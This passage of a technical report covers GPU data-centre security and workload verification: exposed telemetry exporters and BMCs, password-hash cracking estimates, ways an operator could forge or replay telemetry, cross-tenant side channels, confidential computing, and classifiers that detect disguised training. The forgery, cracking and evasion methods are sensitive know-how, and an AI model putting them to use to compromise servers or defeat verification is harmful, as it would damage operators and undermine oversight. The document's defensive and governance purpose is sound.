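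Labels could reveal more than the readings themselves. According to NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Release Notes*, operators have been able to attach job IDs to the readings since May 2024, and since July 2025 they have also been able to attach labels from Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many servers. An operator who gives jobs descriptive names might publish the purpose of a job along with its power draw.

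Lava also found 12,096 open copies of Node Exporter, a similar program for the rest of the server, on machines with high-speed network adapters of the kind used to link GPU servers. One page was enough to identify a Dell server, its operating system, its firmware versions and an active port running at 400 gigabits a second. Katchinskiy pointed out that an attacker who knows the exact versions can go straight to their known vulnerabilities.

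About a quarter of the open DCGM exporters also served debugging pages, which developers use to study the exporter's own performance. Some of these pages kept each request open for as long as the requester chose, so enough simultaneous requests could use up the exporter's memory and crash it. Lava first assumed that operators had turned the pages on by mistake, but then reproduced the problem with an unmodified copy of NVIDIA's official software.

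When the exporter crashes, the GPUs keep running, but the operator can no longer see their readings. The flood of requests could also slow AI jobs by taking processor time and memory from the host. A strict memory limit on the exporter would protect the jobs, but the exporter would then crash sooner.

NVIDIA published a security bulletin on 28 July 2026 and numbered the flaw CVE-2026-47483. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) records a severity of 8.2 out of 10, with high impact on availability, low impact on confidentiality and none on integrity. An outsider could therefore use the flaw to stop the readings and perhaps learn some information, but not to alter the readings.

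NVIDIA had already fixed the problem in version 4.8.2, released on 7 May, almost 12 weeks before the bulletin, by turning the debugging pages off by default. The release notes describe the change in one line and don't mention a vulnerability, so operators had little reason to hurry the update.

Neither Help Net Security nor Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* reports an attack that used the flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded no exploitation on the day of the bulletin. The lack of reported attacks is reassuring but not conclusive, because an operator could easily mistake a deliberate crash for an ordinary one.

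Responsibility for the open pages was often unclear. Lava traced 71 of the DCGM exporters to Voltage Park, a GPU rental company, which confirmed that its customers had installed all of them. Yakir Kadkoda, Lava's co-founder, told Cybernews that providers are expanding faster than they can secure their systems, and that customers often don't know what they are exposing.

A similar program from AMD let outsiders change a GPU's configuration as well as read data. AMD (2026) disclosed in May that one way of installing the program, called Device Metrics Exporter, left a control service open to the network without requiring a login. AMD rated the flaw 9.2 out of 10 but said that firewalls and other network controls greatly reduce the practical risk in modern data centres. Lava's scans give some reason to doubt this, since they found thousands of NVIDIA GPUs on servers where no such control blocked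 access to the exporter.

### Control through the management computer

An attacker who takes over a BMC can do far more than one who crashes an exporter, including installing a different operating system or replacing firmware. Security software on the host doesn't detect this, and reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove the attacker from the BMC.

The attacker can also interfere with the accelerators directly. Turning off one server stops its part of a training job, and the other servers have to wait or restart from a saved copy. On a machine such as the B300, the attacker could instead lower the GPUs' power cap, which slows the work without crashing it. PMFault also used management hardware to reach the CPU's voltage regulators. Since the BMC reports on the server's power supplies and fans, the attacker could falsify those readings to hide the effects.

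Many server manufacturers use AMI's MegaRAC firmware in their BMCs, so one flaw in it can affect several brands. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, disclosed such a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in March 2025. It let an attacker bypass the login on Redfish, a standard interface for sending commands to a BMC. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* gives the flaw's severity as 10 out of 10.

The confirmed devices included the HPE Cray XD670, a server built to hold eight NVIDIA GPUs, according to The Hacker News (2025). AMI released patches on 11 March, but each manufacturer had to add them to its own firmware. Operators then had to take machines out of service to install them, and an operator in the middle of a long training run would be tempted to delay the update.

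There was no evidence of attacks at that point. On 25 June, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, with a deadline of 16 July for action, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. The listing is good evidence that someone exploited the flaw, but the catalogue doesn't name victims, so it doesn't show whether any AI servers were targeted.

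Researchers continue to find weaknesses in BMCs. NVIDIA's offensive security team found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centres and built nine working exploits for them, according to *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*.

Many operators also leave older weaknesses open. In May 2026, Lava found 36,872 BMCs that answered from the public internet through IPMI, an older management interface. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that 24,650 of them would give anyone a hash of a password before login. A hash is a scrambled value that can't be directly reversed, but an attacker can test password guesses against it on their own computer. The BMC receives only one request, so there is no series of failed logins for it to detect. The weakness is part of the IPMI 2.0 design, which dates from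 2004. According to a Dell advisory cited in The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026), there is no patch.

The time needed to try every possible password is

T = Cⁿ / r

where C is the number of possible characters, n is the length of the password and r is the number of guesses per second. Supermicro, whose servers are common in GPU data centres, prints a factory password of ten capital letters on each machine. That gives 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, possibilities. Lava estimated that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour, which implies about 39 billion guesses a second. At the same rate, 16 random letters would take about 35,000 years.

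Lava tested two current Supermicro machines at an American GPU provider that allows such research, and recovered both passwords. The researchers stopped there and reported the access, which the provider then closed. Across the whole survey, they judged that about a third of the captured hashes could be cracked using public word lists or predictable factory password formats.

There is less evidence of actual break-ins. Express Computer's *A 20-year-old flaw just exposed thousands of data centers* reports that attackers are already trying to exploit exposed BMCs. The clearest example in Help Net Security's account is an HPE login page on which someone had posted a ransom note claiming that the server's data was encrypted. Nobody has confirmed this, but whoever posted it had gained enough control to edit the page.

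### How an operator could falsify the record

The operator can interfere with telemetry without the flaw or stolen password that an outsider would need. It could invent readings, leave out certain hours or attribute one GPU's readings to another. It could also replay old readings, for example by submitting last week's from a permitted chatbot service while the GPUs are training a new model.

Invented readings have to agree with each other. A GPU that draws an average of P watts for t seconds uses

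E = P × t

joules of energy. An hour at 650 watts therefore adds 2.34 million joules to NVML's energy counter. If the operator changed the power readings to 300 watts but left the counter alone, a verifier would expect an increase of only 1.08 million joules and would notice the mismatch. The operator would have to change the counter too, and probably also the temperatures, clock speeds and utilisation.

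A replay is harder to detect because all of its figures come from a real job and agree with one another. The operator only has to update the dates and running totals. A verifier might notice that the small random fluctuations exactly match an earlier record, but an operator who expected this check could alter them slightly.

Encryption protects a report only on its way from the exporter to the verifier, so it can't detect a reading that was false before it reached the exporter. It stops other people on the network from reading the report, and the usual web encryption also reveals whether anyone changed it on the way. If the exporter receives a false figure of 300 watts, it encrypts that figure and the verifier receives it intact.

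The operator might also stop reporting and blame a crash. CVE-2026-47483 would make this excuse more believable, because it could make exporters fail. A verifier therefore has to decide in advance how many missing readings to accept.

These possibilities follow from the operator's control of the software, not from a documented case of an operator deceiving a verifier.

### When an honest reading is wrong

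Built-in sensors can be far off without any tampering. The power sensor on the A100 and H100, as Yang and colleagues found, misses 75% of the running time. The true average over one 100-millisecond interval is

P = 0.25 × Pₛ + 0.75 × Pᵤ

where Pₛ is the average power while the sensor is measuring and Pᵤ is the average for the rest of the time. Suppose the sensor shows 300 watts on a GPU that can draw anything from 70 to 700 watts. The true average could then be as low as about 128 watts or as high as 600.

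Errors near these extremes would last only if the work rose and fell in step with the sensor. The timing of most jobs drifts relative to the sensor, so high and low errors tend to cancel out over many readings. A calibration error does not cancel out, so a sensor that reads 5% too low will still read 5% too low over a longer recording.

The same command can also measure different things on different machines. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the original power option in nvidia-smi returns a one-second average on GPUs from the A100's generation onwards but an instantaneous reading on older ones. Yang and colleagues also found that the NVML documentation hadn't been updated to reflect the options NVIDIA added in 2023. An inspector who used the same command to compare old and new GPUs could see a difference in power readings caused by how the readings are defined.

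Exporters have also introduced errors. According to NVIDIA's release notes, until July 2026 DCGM Exporter marked the bandwidth of NVLink, NVIDIA's link between GPUs, as a running total when it was a current value. Monitoring software that relied on this would have calculated meaningless rates. The update that fixed the error also changed the label "Hostname" to "hostname", so a dashboard that still searched for the old spelling could show no data for a server that was reporting normally.

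Even accurate meters give different readings if they measure different equipment. Eight GPUs at 500 watts each draw 4,000 watts, but a meter on the server's supply cable might show 5,500 because it includes the CPUs, the fans and the losses in the power supply. A verifier needs to know the normal difference before it can treat an unusual one as suspicious.

Running a known, steady job helps distinguish a faulty sensor from falsified readings. A faulty sensor will probably show a similar error each time the job runs, while an operator would have reason to falsify readings only during work it wants to hide. The test can't prove that the operator is honest, because the operator could report correctly whenever it knows a test is running.

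### Logins, separate networks and signed readings

Securing an open exporter takes little effort. DCGM Exporter has supported logins and encryption since January 2024, more than two years before Lava found thousands of GPUs on pages without either. Operators can also restrict the page to a private network, and anyone using a version older than 4.8.2 should upgrade. A login does not prevent an operator from sending false figures.

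BMCs belong on a separate management network that neither the internet nor customers' programs can reach. Operators should replace factory passwords and turn off IPMI where they can. But a provider may put many customers' servers on one management network, and Express Computer warns that an attacker could then, in theory, use one compromised BMC to reach others. Dividing the network by customer would limit how far such an attack could spread.

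Putting the BMC on a separate network wouldn't block every route to it. Censys describes the MegaRAC flaw as a bypass through the Redfish host interface, which connects the BMC to the server's operating system. A customer who rents a whole server controls that operating system and might attack the BMC from there, so the firmware still needs patching.

Signed readings address false reports more directly. A device with a secret key k could produce a signature

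s = Sign(k, device ID, count, nonce, reading)

where the count rises by one with every reading and the nonce is a random number that the verifier has just sent. The verifier checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't be used to create new signatures. If anyone changes the reading afterwards, the check fails. The device ID prevents the operator from passing off one GPU's readings as another's, and a missing count reveals a missing reading. The nonce prevents replay, because last week's signature can't contain a number that the verifier chose today. The device must also take the measurement after it receives the nonce, or it could put a new signature on an old reading.

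Signing readings helps only if the operator can't get the key. If the exporter signs them, an operator with administrator rights can sign false ones. A key locked inside the GPU would be much better, because the driver and the exporter could then block a reading but not change it undetected. The verifier would also need evidence that the GPU is running genuine firmware. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about itself and its software, can provide that evidence. NVIDIA's release notes for DCGM Exporter, up to September 2026, list no feature for signing individual readings.

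A valid signature proves that a device with the right key signed that exact figure, but not that the figure is correct. If someone has short-circuited the card's shunt resistors, the GPU will sign a reading that is too low. If the operator never declares a GPU to the verifier, the verifier will have no signature to check and won't notice that one is missing, although a meter on the building's supply would still include that GPU's power.

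## How access limits, partitioning and confidential computing reduce the exposure

Signing telemetry readings can expose forgeries, but it doesn't stop an attacker from reading accurate data. To prevent that, an operator can restrict access to telemetry, give customers separate hardware or encrypt their work. These defences have to be in place before an attack because, as Mohammadi and colleagues note, attackers who only observe are hard to detect.

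### Restricting telemetry

An operator can restrict GPU telemetry to administrators with almost no loss of speed. This would stop an ordinary program from identifying models the way *Energon* did. In response to that attack, NVIDIA recommended turning telemetry off for security-sensitive work.

The host's own readings need the same treatment. Sanjaya and colleagues list RAPL, Intel's software interface for CPU energy figures, as one source of power traces. They also describe attacks that need no sensor because they infer changes in power from small differences in timing.

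If customers need some readings, the operator can average them over longer periods. Suppose a GPU in a training job draws 600 watts for 0.6 seconds while it computes, then 200 watts for 0.4 seconds while it exchanges gradients. Each one-second cycle uses

0.6 × 600 + 0.4 × 200 = 440 joules

so the average power is 440 watts. Fast readings show a swing of 400 watts every second, which reveals the length of a training step. In one-minute averages, the swing almost disappears. During a cycle, energy use runs at most 96 joules ahead of or behind the average (0.6 × 160), so a window that cuts a cycle short is off by at most 96 / 60 = 1.6 watts. The total for an hour is still 1.584 million joules, or 0.44 kilowatt-hours, and the operator can bill for it correctly.

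An attacker can still learn from averaged power readings. A model that draws 440 watts all day can be distinguished from one that draws 250, and the minute in which a job starts or stops is easy to see. Rounding the figures protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can average many readings. If small fluctuations make 60% of readings round to 400 watts and 40% round to 500, the average is 440 watts.

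Delaying the readings stops an attacker from using them to time an attack, such as for when a server is busiest, but the attacker can still identify a model just as well from a day-old trace.

Operators can't work under these limits themselves. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) points out that large companies may run millions of servers, which technicians have to manage remotely. An overheating alarm is little use to them if it arrives an hour late. Averages can also hide faults. If a GPU that normally draws 600 watts overheats and drops to 300 watts for 30 seconds, its energy use for the hour falls by only 0.4%, even though every other GPU in the job may have had to wait for it.

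A sensible policy would therefore give frequent readings to the operator's safety and repair systems, and only energy totals to the billing system. Customers could see detailed readings for GPUs they don't share. The operator can still read everything under this policy.

### Dividing one GPU among customers

NVIDIA's MIG feature partitions a GPU into up to seven instances that run at the same time. According to NVIDIA, each instance has its own processors and its own path through the memory system, including separate cache banks, memory controllers and address buses. A spy process that fills its share of the cache therefore pushes out only its own data.

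But the instances still share one chip and one card, including its voltage regulators, cooler and PCIe connector to the host. Separating all of these would amount to building seven smaller GPUs. The card's power sensor measures the combined draw of all the instances, so if a customer's own instance is idle and the card's power rises by 60 watts, at least one of the other six has probably become busier. Miao and colleagues showed that the PCIe link also leaks information between instances.

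Researchers have also found shared parts inside the chip. A GPU keeps recent address translations in small caches called translation lookaside buffers (TLBs). In *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) found that instances share the last-level TLB. They used it as a covert channel that carried more than 25,000 bits a second with over 99.5% accuracy, even while the victim trained a neural network. They also built a defence that blocked the channel. In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) attacked the cache partitions themselves with memory barriers, which are instructions that make a program wait for its earlier memory operations to finish.

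The most recent attack targets the GH200, which joins an NVIDIA GPU to a 72-core CPU and lets the GPU read the host's memory directly. Hardware counters track how often the GPU reads each region of that memory. After 256 reads of a region, the driver moves its data into the GPU's own memory. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) shows that all MIG instances share one pool of counters. A spy can read its own data 254 times, pause and then read it twice more. If the data doesn't move, another program has taken over the counter during the pause.

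The instances also shared a driver, which takes longer to move the spy's data when it is busy with other customers' requests. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used these delays to identify language models in another instance with accuracy of around 90% or better. When they trained the classifier on one provider's GH200 and used it on another's, accuracy across 20 models was 72%, compared with 5% for guessing. They also estimated how many tokens a small Google model had processed, with an average error of 4.6. They assumed one request at a time for that estimate, and batching requests would make it harder.

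NVIDIA told the researchers that it didn't consider this a security issue because the leak was coarse and because untrusted customers don't share NVLink. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't need a shared link, which is true because it works through the counters and the driver. It is fair to call the leak coarse, since it doesn't reveal a model's weights or the text, but some customers will still want to keep secret what it does reveal, which is the model's identity and the length of its answers.

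The customers' programs in these tests ran in containers, which separate programs but share one driver. NVIDIA's vGPU software would give each customer its own driver, but it doesn't support the GH200's Arm processor. It also may not fully solve the problem. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite a recent attack, MIGraine, that crossed between MIG instances even when each belonged to a separate vGPU. They recommend giving each instance its own counters, which would require new hardware.

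MIG's main drawback is reduced flexibility. Dividing an 80-gigabyte H100 seven ways gives each customer at most about 11 gigabytes, but a model with eight billion 16-bit weights needs 16 gigabytes for the weights alone. In a comparison for the A100, NVIDIA also lists NVLink as unavailable to virtual GPUs built on MIG. Customers who train or serve large models need whole GPUs, so MIG is mostly an option for small models.

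### Renting a whole GPU or a whole server

A customer with a whole GPU does not share its caches, memory or power sensor with other customers. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) describes sharing hardware with the victim as essential to these attacks. But the GPUs in a server still share the host and often the links between them.

Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2025), in *NVBleed*, demonstrated a leak through NVLink. One of their covert channels carried more than 70,000 bits a second between two GPUs, with an error rate of about 5%. The leak also crossed between virtual machines on Google's cloud, where they identified, with an F1 score above 88%, the 3D characters that another customer was drawing in Blender. Attacks that rely on filling the link should be harder on newer, faster versions of NVLink.

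The researchers suggest restricting access to NVLink's traffic counters and giving programs a less precise clock. An attacker could partly make up for the less precise clock by averaging repeated measurements, and the clock change would inconvenience customers who need precise timing to speed up their own programs.

Renting the whole server removes other customers from the CPU, the PCIe switches and the links between its GPUs. The customer may still share a network, a rack's power supply and a management network with others, and the operator keeps control of the BMC. Renting the whole server also does not keep out a malicious program that the customer installs by mistake.

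Renting a whole server can leave hardware idle. A customer who needs one GPU for ten hours uses ten GPU-hours, but renting an eight-GPU server for that time reserves 80. A company that already fills all eight GPUs gets the extra protection at almost no additional cost.

### How a confidential GPU proves its identity

Even on a dedicated server, the operator can normally read the customer's data. With confidential computing, the customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine. An Intel or AMD processor encrypts that machine's memory with a key that the host's operating system never receives. NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs, starting with the H100.

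Before sending any secrets, the customer needs evidence that the GPU is genuine. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) intercepted messages between the driver and the GPU to reconstruct how an H100 provides this evidence. NVIDIA builds a unique secret key into every chip. When the GPU starts, it combines this key with hashes of its firmware to create an attestation key.

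Software in the customer's virtual machine then checks a chain of five certificates that links the attestation key to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, so a compromised driver can't substitute a false one. It also queries NVIDIA's online service to check whether any certificate has been revoked. Next, it requests a report that the GPU signs with its attestation key. The report contains 64 measurement records, which the software compares with reference values from NVIDIA. If a value doesn't match, the check fails, and the customer shouldn't use the GPU.

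A successful GPU attestation check shows that a real NVIDIA GPU started with approved firmware in the expected mode, but it doesn't identify the model that will run on the GPU. The CPU's attestation covers the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch, so a customer has to check both attestations. The customer also has to trust NVIDIA, which issues the certificates and the reference values.

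### Encrypted data on PCIe

The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so data passes through a staging area that the host can see. To send a prompt, the driver encrypts it in private memory and copies the result to the staging area. The GPU fetches it from there and decrypts it into a protected part of its own memory. Answers return the same way. The method, AES-GCM, can be written as

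(C, T) = Encrypt(k, IV, m)

where m is the message, k is a secret key that the driver and the GPU agreed on at startup, C is the encrypted message and T is a tag that reveals tampering. IV is a value that changes with every message. If the customer sends the same prompt twice, the two encrypted versions look unrelated. If an attacker changes one bit, the tag no longer matches. A replayed message also fails, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, because the receiver keeps its own count of the IV and has already moved on.

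The host can still see when data moves and how much. The data is unencrypted inside the GPU's memory because the processors have to work on it. Protecting it from flipped bits there still requires error-correcting memory.

In a system with eight GPUs from the Hopper generation (which includes the H100), the GPUs encrypt traffic to the host but not traffic over NVLink. Blackwell GPUs encrypt both.

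Gu and colleagues looked for gaps by acting as a hostile host. Without confidential mode, about 8% of their 4.2 million reads of an H100's control registers returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 reads) with it on. The researchers couldn't determine what most of the registers still visible in confidential mode do, and they ask NVIDIA to explain why those registers need to stay visible.

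They also found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves the surrounding bookkeeping data readable. A hostile host could follow the progress of commands and perhaps repeat, reorder or drop some by changing the pointers that mark the next one. Large transfers took measurably longer than small ones, which could reveal their size. When the GPU erased memory, the host could see the commands and tamper with the completion signal, but it couldn't alter the commands.

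These leaks reveal activity, but the paper doesn't report using them to recover a model's weights or a user's prompts. The researchers could test only one GPU at a time, with drivers that predate the paper, and couldn't inspect the closed part of NVIDIA's software that launches most AI work. Their results are evidence that the main data paths are encrypted, but some uncertainty remains about the rest.

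### Performance counters and other telemetry

Confidential mode turns off the GPU's performance counters. Developers can turn them back on in a separate mode called CC-DevTools, which keeps the encryption but removes this protection. The attestation report shows when a GPU is in that mode, so a customer can refuse to use that GPU.

Turning off the GPU's performance counters doesn't affect the host CPU's. Gu and colleagues cite attacks that used CPU performance counters against confidential virtual machines on both AMD and Intel processors. A flaw in such a virtual machine is also serious for the GPU, because the virtual machine holds the customer's data and the keys for communicating with the GPU.

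The BMC gets less information in confidential mode. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU blocks every management path to customer data and otherwise provides only anonymous information about the card's health. They don't list which readings this includes.

Power and utilisation readings continue in some form when confidential mode is on. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a test in which the GPU drew 545 watts at 68% utilisation with the mode on, compared with 577 watts at 70% with it off. Even if the operator couldn't read these figures, it could measure power at the server's supply cable, so encryption doesn't hide how hard a GPU is working.

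The same limits affect a verifier checking an operator's own work. The verifier loses the counters and any readable traffic on the PCIe link, but gains signed evidence of the GPU's identity, firmware and mode.

### What the vendors exclude

Nertney and Mandakolathur say that NVIDIA's protection does not cover sophisticated physical attacks or denial of service. An operator can always cut the power or the network. Gu and colleagues' example of a sophisticated physical attack is opening the chip's package to probe its internal connections, which they note could easily destroy the chip.

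NVIDIA closes two side channels, the performance counters and the BMC's access to customer data, but promises nothing about radio emissions or power draw. Its reply to *PAGE404* suggests that it doesn't regard every timing leak as a flaw, even when the leak crosses a boundary that it advertises as secure.

In 2025, physical attacks undermined attestation on some server platforms with Intel and AMD processors, and both companies replied that they don't promise protection against such attacks. This matters for GPUs because NVIDIA's confidential mode relies on one of those processors. NVIDIA aims to protect against devices that tap PCIe or memory connections, but a customer can't count on that protection if the processor's maker doesn't promise it.

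NVIDIA's documents also differ on whether customers can combine confidential computing with MIG. NVIDIA advertises that confidential computing isolates MIG instances from each other on Hopper and Blackwell, but the modes in the 2025 white paper assign only whole GPUs to a virtual machine. Anyone who plans to share a confidential GPU should check what the provider's hardware and software support.

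### What confidential computing costs

NVIDIA reports minimal slowdowns for inference on Blackwell GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured a server with eight B200s and found that the slowdown depends heavily on the software. They work for Confidential.ai, which probably has an interest in showing small slowdowns, but they also publish the bad results.

| Work on B200 GPUs | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Inference with well-configured software | About 1% to 3% |
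| Inference with some standard software | 30% to 40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

Most of the inference penalty comes from sending commands to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. One serving program sent about 185 commands per decode step, which should add roughly 2.2 milliseconds. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. Using CUDA Graphs to combine the commands removes most of the delay. In a simplified test that put the whole step into one graph, confidential mode added only 4%.

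The training slowdown is harder to remove because it comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. It would add three or four days to a 30-day job. The tests covered a single server, so they don't measure the slowdown in a large training run that also sends data between thousands of servers.

Confidential mode also slows copies from the host to the GPU. The paper gives speeds of 3.5 and about 10 gigabytes a second in different tests, compared with 51.6 normally. Copying a 140-gigabyte model would take between 14 and 40 seconds instead of about three. The delay matters little for a model that stays loaded for days, but more for a service that swaps models often. Engineers also lose their usual profiling tools, so slow programs are harder to diagnose.

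### Which attackers each defence stops

None of these defences hides the size and timing of a chatbot's packets from a network observer, who therefore doesn't appear in the table.

| Defence | Co-tenant or ordinary program | Operator | Person near the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted telemetry | Stops attacks that read sensors or counters, but not timing attacks | No effect | No effect |
| MIG | Stops most attacks through caches and memory, but not through PCIe or other shared parts | No effect | No effect |
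| Whole GPU | Stops attacks within the GPU, but not through NVLink or the host | No effect | No effect |
| Whole server | Stops other customers on the machine, but not malicious software that the customer installs | No effect | No effect |
| Confidential computing | Protects data and GPU counters, but may leave timing leaks in shared hardware | Blocks direct access to data and weights, but not measurement of activity or shutdown | Protects against PCIe taps, but not radio receivers or sophisticated attacks |

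## How well a single signal can check what an accelerator is running

A verifier can check an operator's work with the same counters and power readings that attackers exploit. It needs to learn only whether the operator has permission for the kind of work being run, not which model is running. In proposals for agreements on AI, this usually means distinguishing training from inference. But the operator may be trying to hide training, and the verifier may have to monitor thousands of GPUs for months without constant false alarms.

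One method is to train a classifier on labelled examples of permitted and prohibited work, much as attackers train one on known models. The other is to record only permitted work and flag anything that differs from those recordings. A classifier may miss prohibited work that is unlike its examples. Reference recordings avoid that problem, but they have to cover everything the operator is allowed to run.

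### Comparing a GPU's counters with a trusted run

*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes software that detects attacks on GPU programs by comparing the GPU's performance counter readings while a program runs with those from earlier, trusted runs.

One long recording makes a poor reference on a GPU. Thousands of threads run at once, and an early delay shifts everything that follows, so even a correct run may not line up with the recording. ShadowScope therefore divides the trace into segments, usually one per kernel. The program runs a tiny marker function before and after each kernel. This function uses a memory operation that ordinary kernels rarely need, so a jump in that operation's counter marks the boundary. The markers can also carry details such as input size, which the software uses to select the right reference.

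The software then shifts each segment against its reference to find the best alignment and calculates how closely the two shapes match, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A score above 0.8 passes. The software raises an alarm only after four failures in a row, so one badly aligned segment doesn't trigger it.

Almusaddar and colleagues tested four kinds of attack. For each program, they collected 100 reference traces, 100 traces from normal runs and 100 from runs under attack. The percentages below are averages over several programs.

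| Attack | GPU | Attacks detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting memory to run the attacker's code | Tesla V100 | 96% | 9% |
| Making a neural network skip some of its layers | Tesla V100 | 95% | 2% |
| Rowhammer | RTX 4060 | About 100% | 4% |
| Slowing other programs through memory refresh | RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% |

Very short kernels caused many of the false alarms. For one sorting program, the software wrongly flagged 25% of normal runs because the counters supplied fewer than 20 readings before a kernel ended. Other programs on the GPU also disturb the counts. When copies of an unrelated program ran beside an image network, its similarity score against undisturbed runs fell from 0.98 to 0.90, which the researchers think could increase false alarms. The Rowhammer result shows that the software detected the attack's rapid memory accesses, but it doesn't show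 that the software could tell whether any bits had flipped.

All these results assume that nobody has falsified the counters or the data collected from them. The attacker was an ordinary user who couldn't do this, but an operator who controls the driver could. ShadowScope also can't work if the operator or confidential mode has turned the counters off. The researchers propose moving the comparison into the GPU, so that software would no longer need access to the counters. They simulated this on a GPU design from 2010, where it slowed programs by 4.6% on average, but they didn't build the hardware.

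### Classifiers trained on labelled work

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier to detect whether a GPU is training a model. They took nine NVML readings every second, including power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and PCIe traffic. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. The runs included training, inference and other work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

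The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the power rises and falls regularly, to a 30-second window of readings, and the trees then vote. The forest classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training.

A high power reading doesn't prove that a GPU is training. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, because the backward pass needs about twice as much as the forward pass, but inference can work the chip just as hard. On an H100, Rahman and Tajdari found that 101 of 286 non-training workloads had a balance of arithmetic and memory traffic within the range typical of training. The version of the classifier they propose to deploy therefore separates training from inference by how the readings change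 over time and ignores their absolute levels.

When the researchers left one GPU model out of the training data, the classifier was still at least 99.4% accurate on that model. This is higher than its overall accuracy of 98.2%, perhaps because the training data included many of the same workloads running on the other eight models. Because of this overlap, the test does not show whether the method transfers to new kinds of work. A classifier trained on a single consumer card did much worse, often scoring below 50% on data-centre GPUs.

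Disguised training is harder for the classifier to recognise. Over five rounds, the researchers invented 20 families of disguise and measured how well the classifier recognised each one after being trained on the others. Average accuracy was 95.2% for disguises designed without access to the classifier's inner workings, and 43% to 87% for those designed with that access. Detection rose to 100% once the researchers added examples of a disguise to the classifier's training data, but an operator with a new disguise is unlikely to give the verifier any examples.

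The classifier also depends on honest telemetry. An operator who could forge NVML readings wouldn't need to disguise the work at all.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that weakness by clamping a current probe around the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200. In practice, the verifier would own the probe. The researchers took about 10 million readings a second and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 open language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including idling.

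Another random forest sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work. It was 97% accurate on language models it had not seen, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common class. Training stood out mainly because the current dipped briefly during the optimiser update, which probably spends most of its time waiting for memory. Accuracy was still about 95% when the researchers reduced the sampling rate from 10 million readings a second to about 38,000.

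Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded four kinds of disguised training, which ran 28% to 69% slower than ordinary training in the models for which they give figures. When they left each disguise out of the classifier's training data in turn, it caught at least 99% of traces for three of them and 48% to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that detects the optimiser's dip raised the last figure to at least 98%. But they designed the rule for that disguise, so the result doesn't show how well it would work against an unfamiliar one. They also misreport Rahman and Tajdari's overall accuracy, 98.2%, as the average on unseen disguises.

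Neither study tested a busy chatbot service, which is probably the most common kind of work an operator would declare. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings cover only prompt processing, not text generation, and Rahman and Tajdari list serving many users at once among the gaps in their data.

This gap matters when someone else uses the classifiers. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used new recordings from an H200 to test two that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One flagged only 2.4% of prompt processing as training but missed every window of one hidden training run. The other, whose training data included disguised work, caught that run but also flagged all the prompt processing as training. Kimpson used a much smaller language model and a different sampling rate, so the test doesn't contradict the original results. It shows that a verifier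 can't assume a classifier will work on another operator's jobs without testing it on them first.

### Checking for anything undeclared

Kimpson's main experiment used reference recordings instead. The operator declares what a GPU will run, the verifier records examples of that work on the same GPU, and a monitor later flags anything that looks different. A probe on the H200's supply cable took about 200,000 readings a second, for 23.4 hours in total. The declared work was a language model with 168 million weights processing prompts or generating text, along with idle periods.

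To build the monitor's profile of the declared work, software cuts recordings of that work into five-second windows, reduces each window to 25 features and repeatedly splits the collection at random values. A window unlike the rest takes few splits to separate, so windows that need fewer splits get higher scores. Kimpson then used separate recordings of declared work to set a threshold that 5% of their windows exceeded. In operation, the monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows scored above the threshold.

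To test the monitor, Kimpson hid training episodes lasting from about five seconds to four minutes inside declared inference. The monitor found all 188 episodes that the recordings captured completely. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, presumably because of the previous episode, and the monitor typically found the other 141 within three seconds. It also flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in other kinds of disguised training. None of these disguises was in the reference recordings, but Kimpson didn't adapt any of them to defeat this monitor.

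There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but 8.35 of those hours were idle time. The GPU was generating text for only 0.475 hours, or 28.5 minutes, and processed no prompts. The monitor raised no alarms during those 28.5 minutes, but that is weak evidence of a low rate. If alarms occur at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is

e^(−λt)

With t = 0.475, this chance falls to 5% when λ is about 6.3, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about six an hour, or 150 a day. Ruling that out would require longer recordings of real work.

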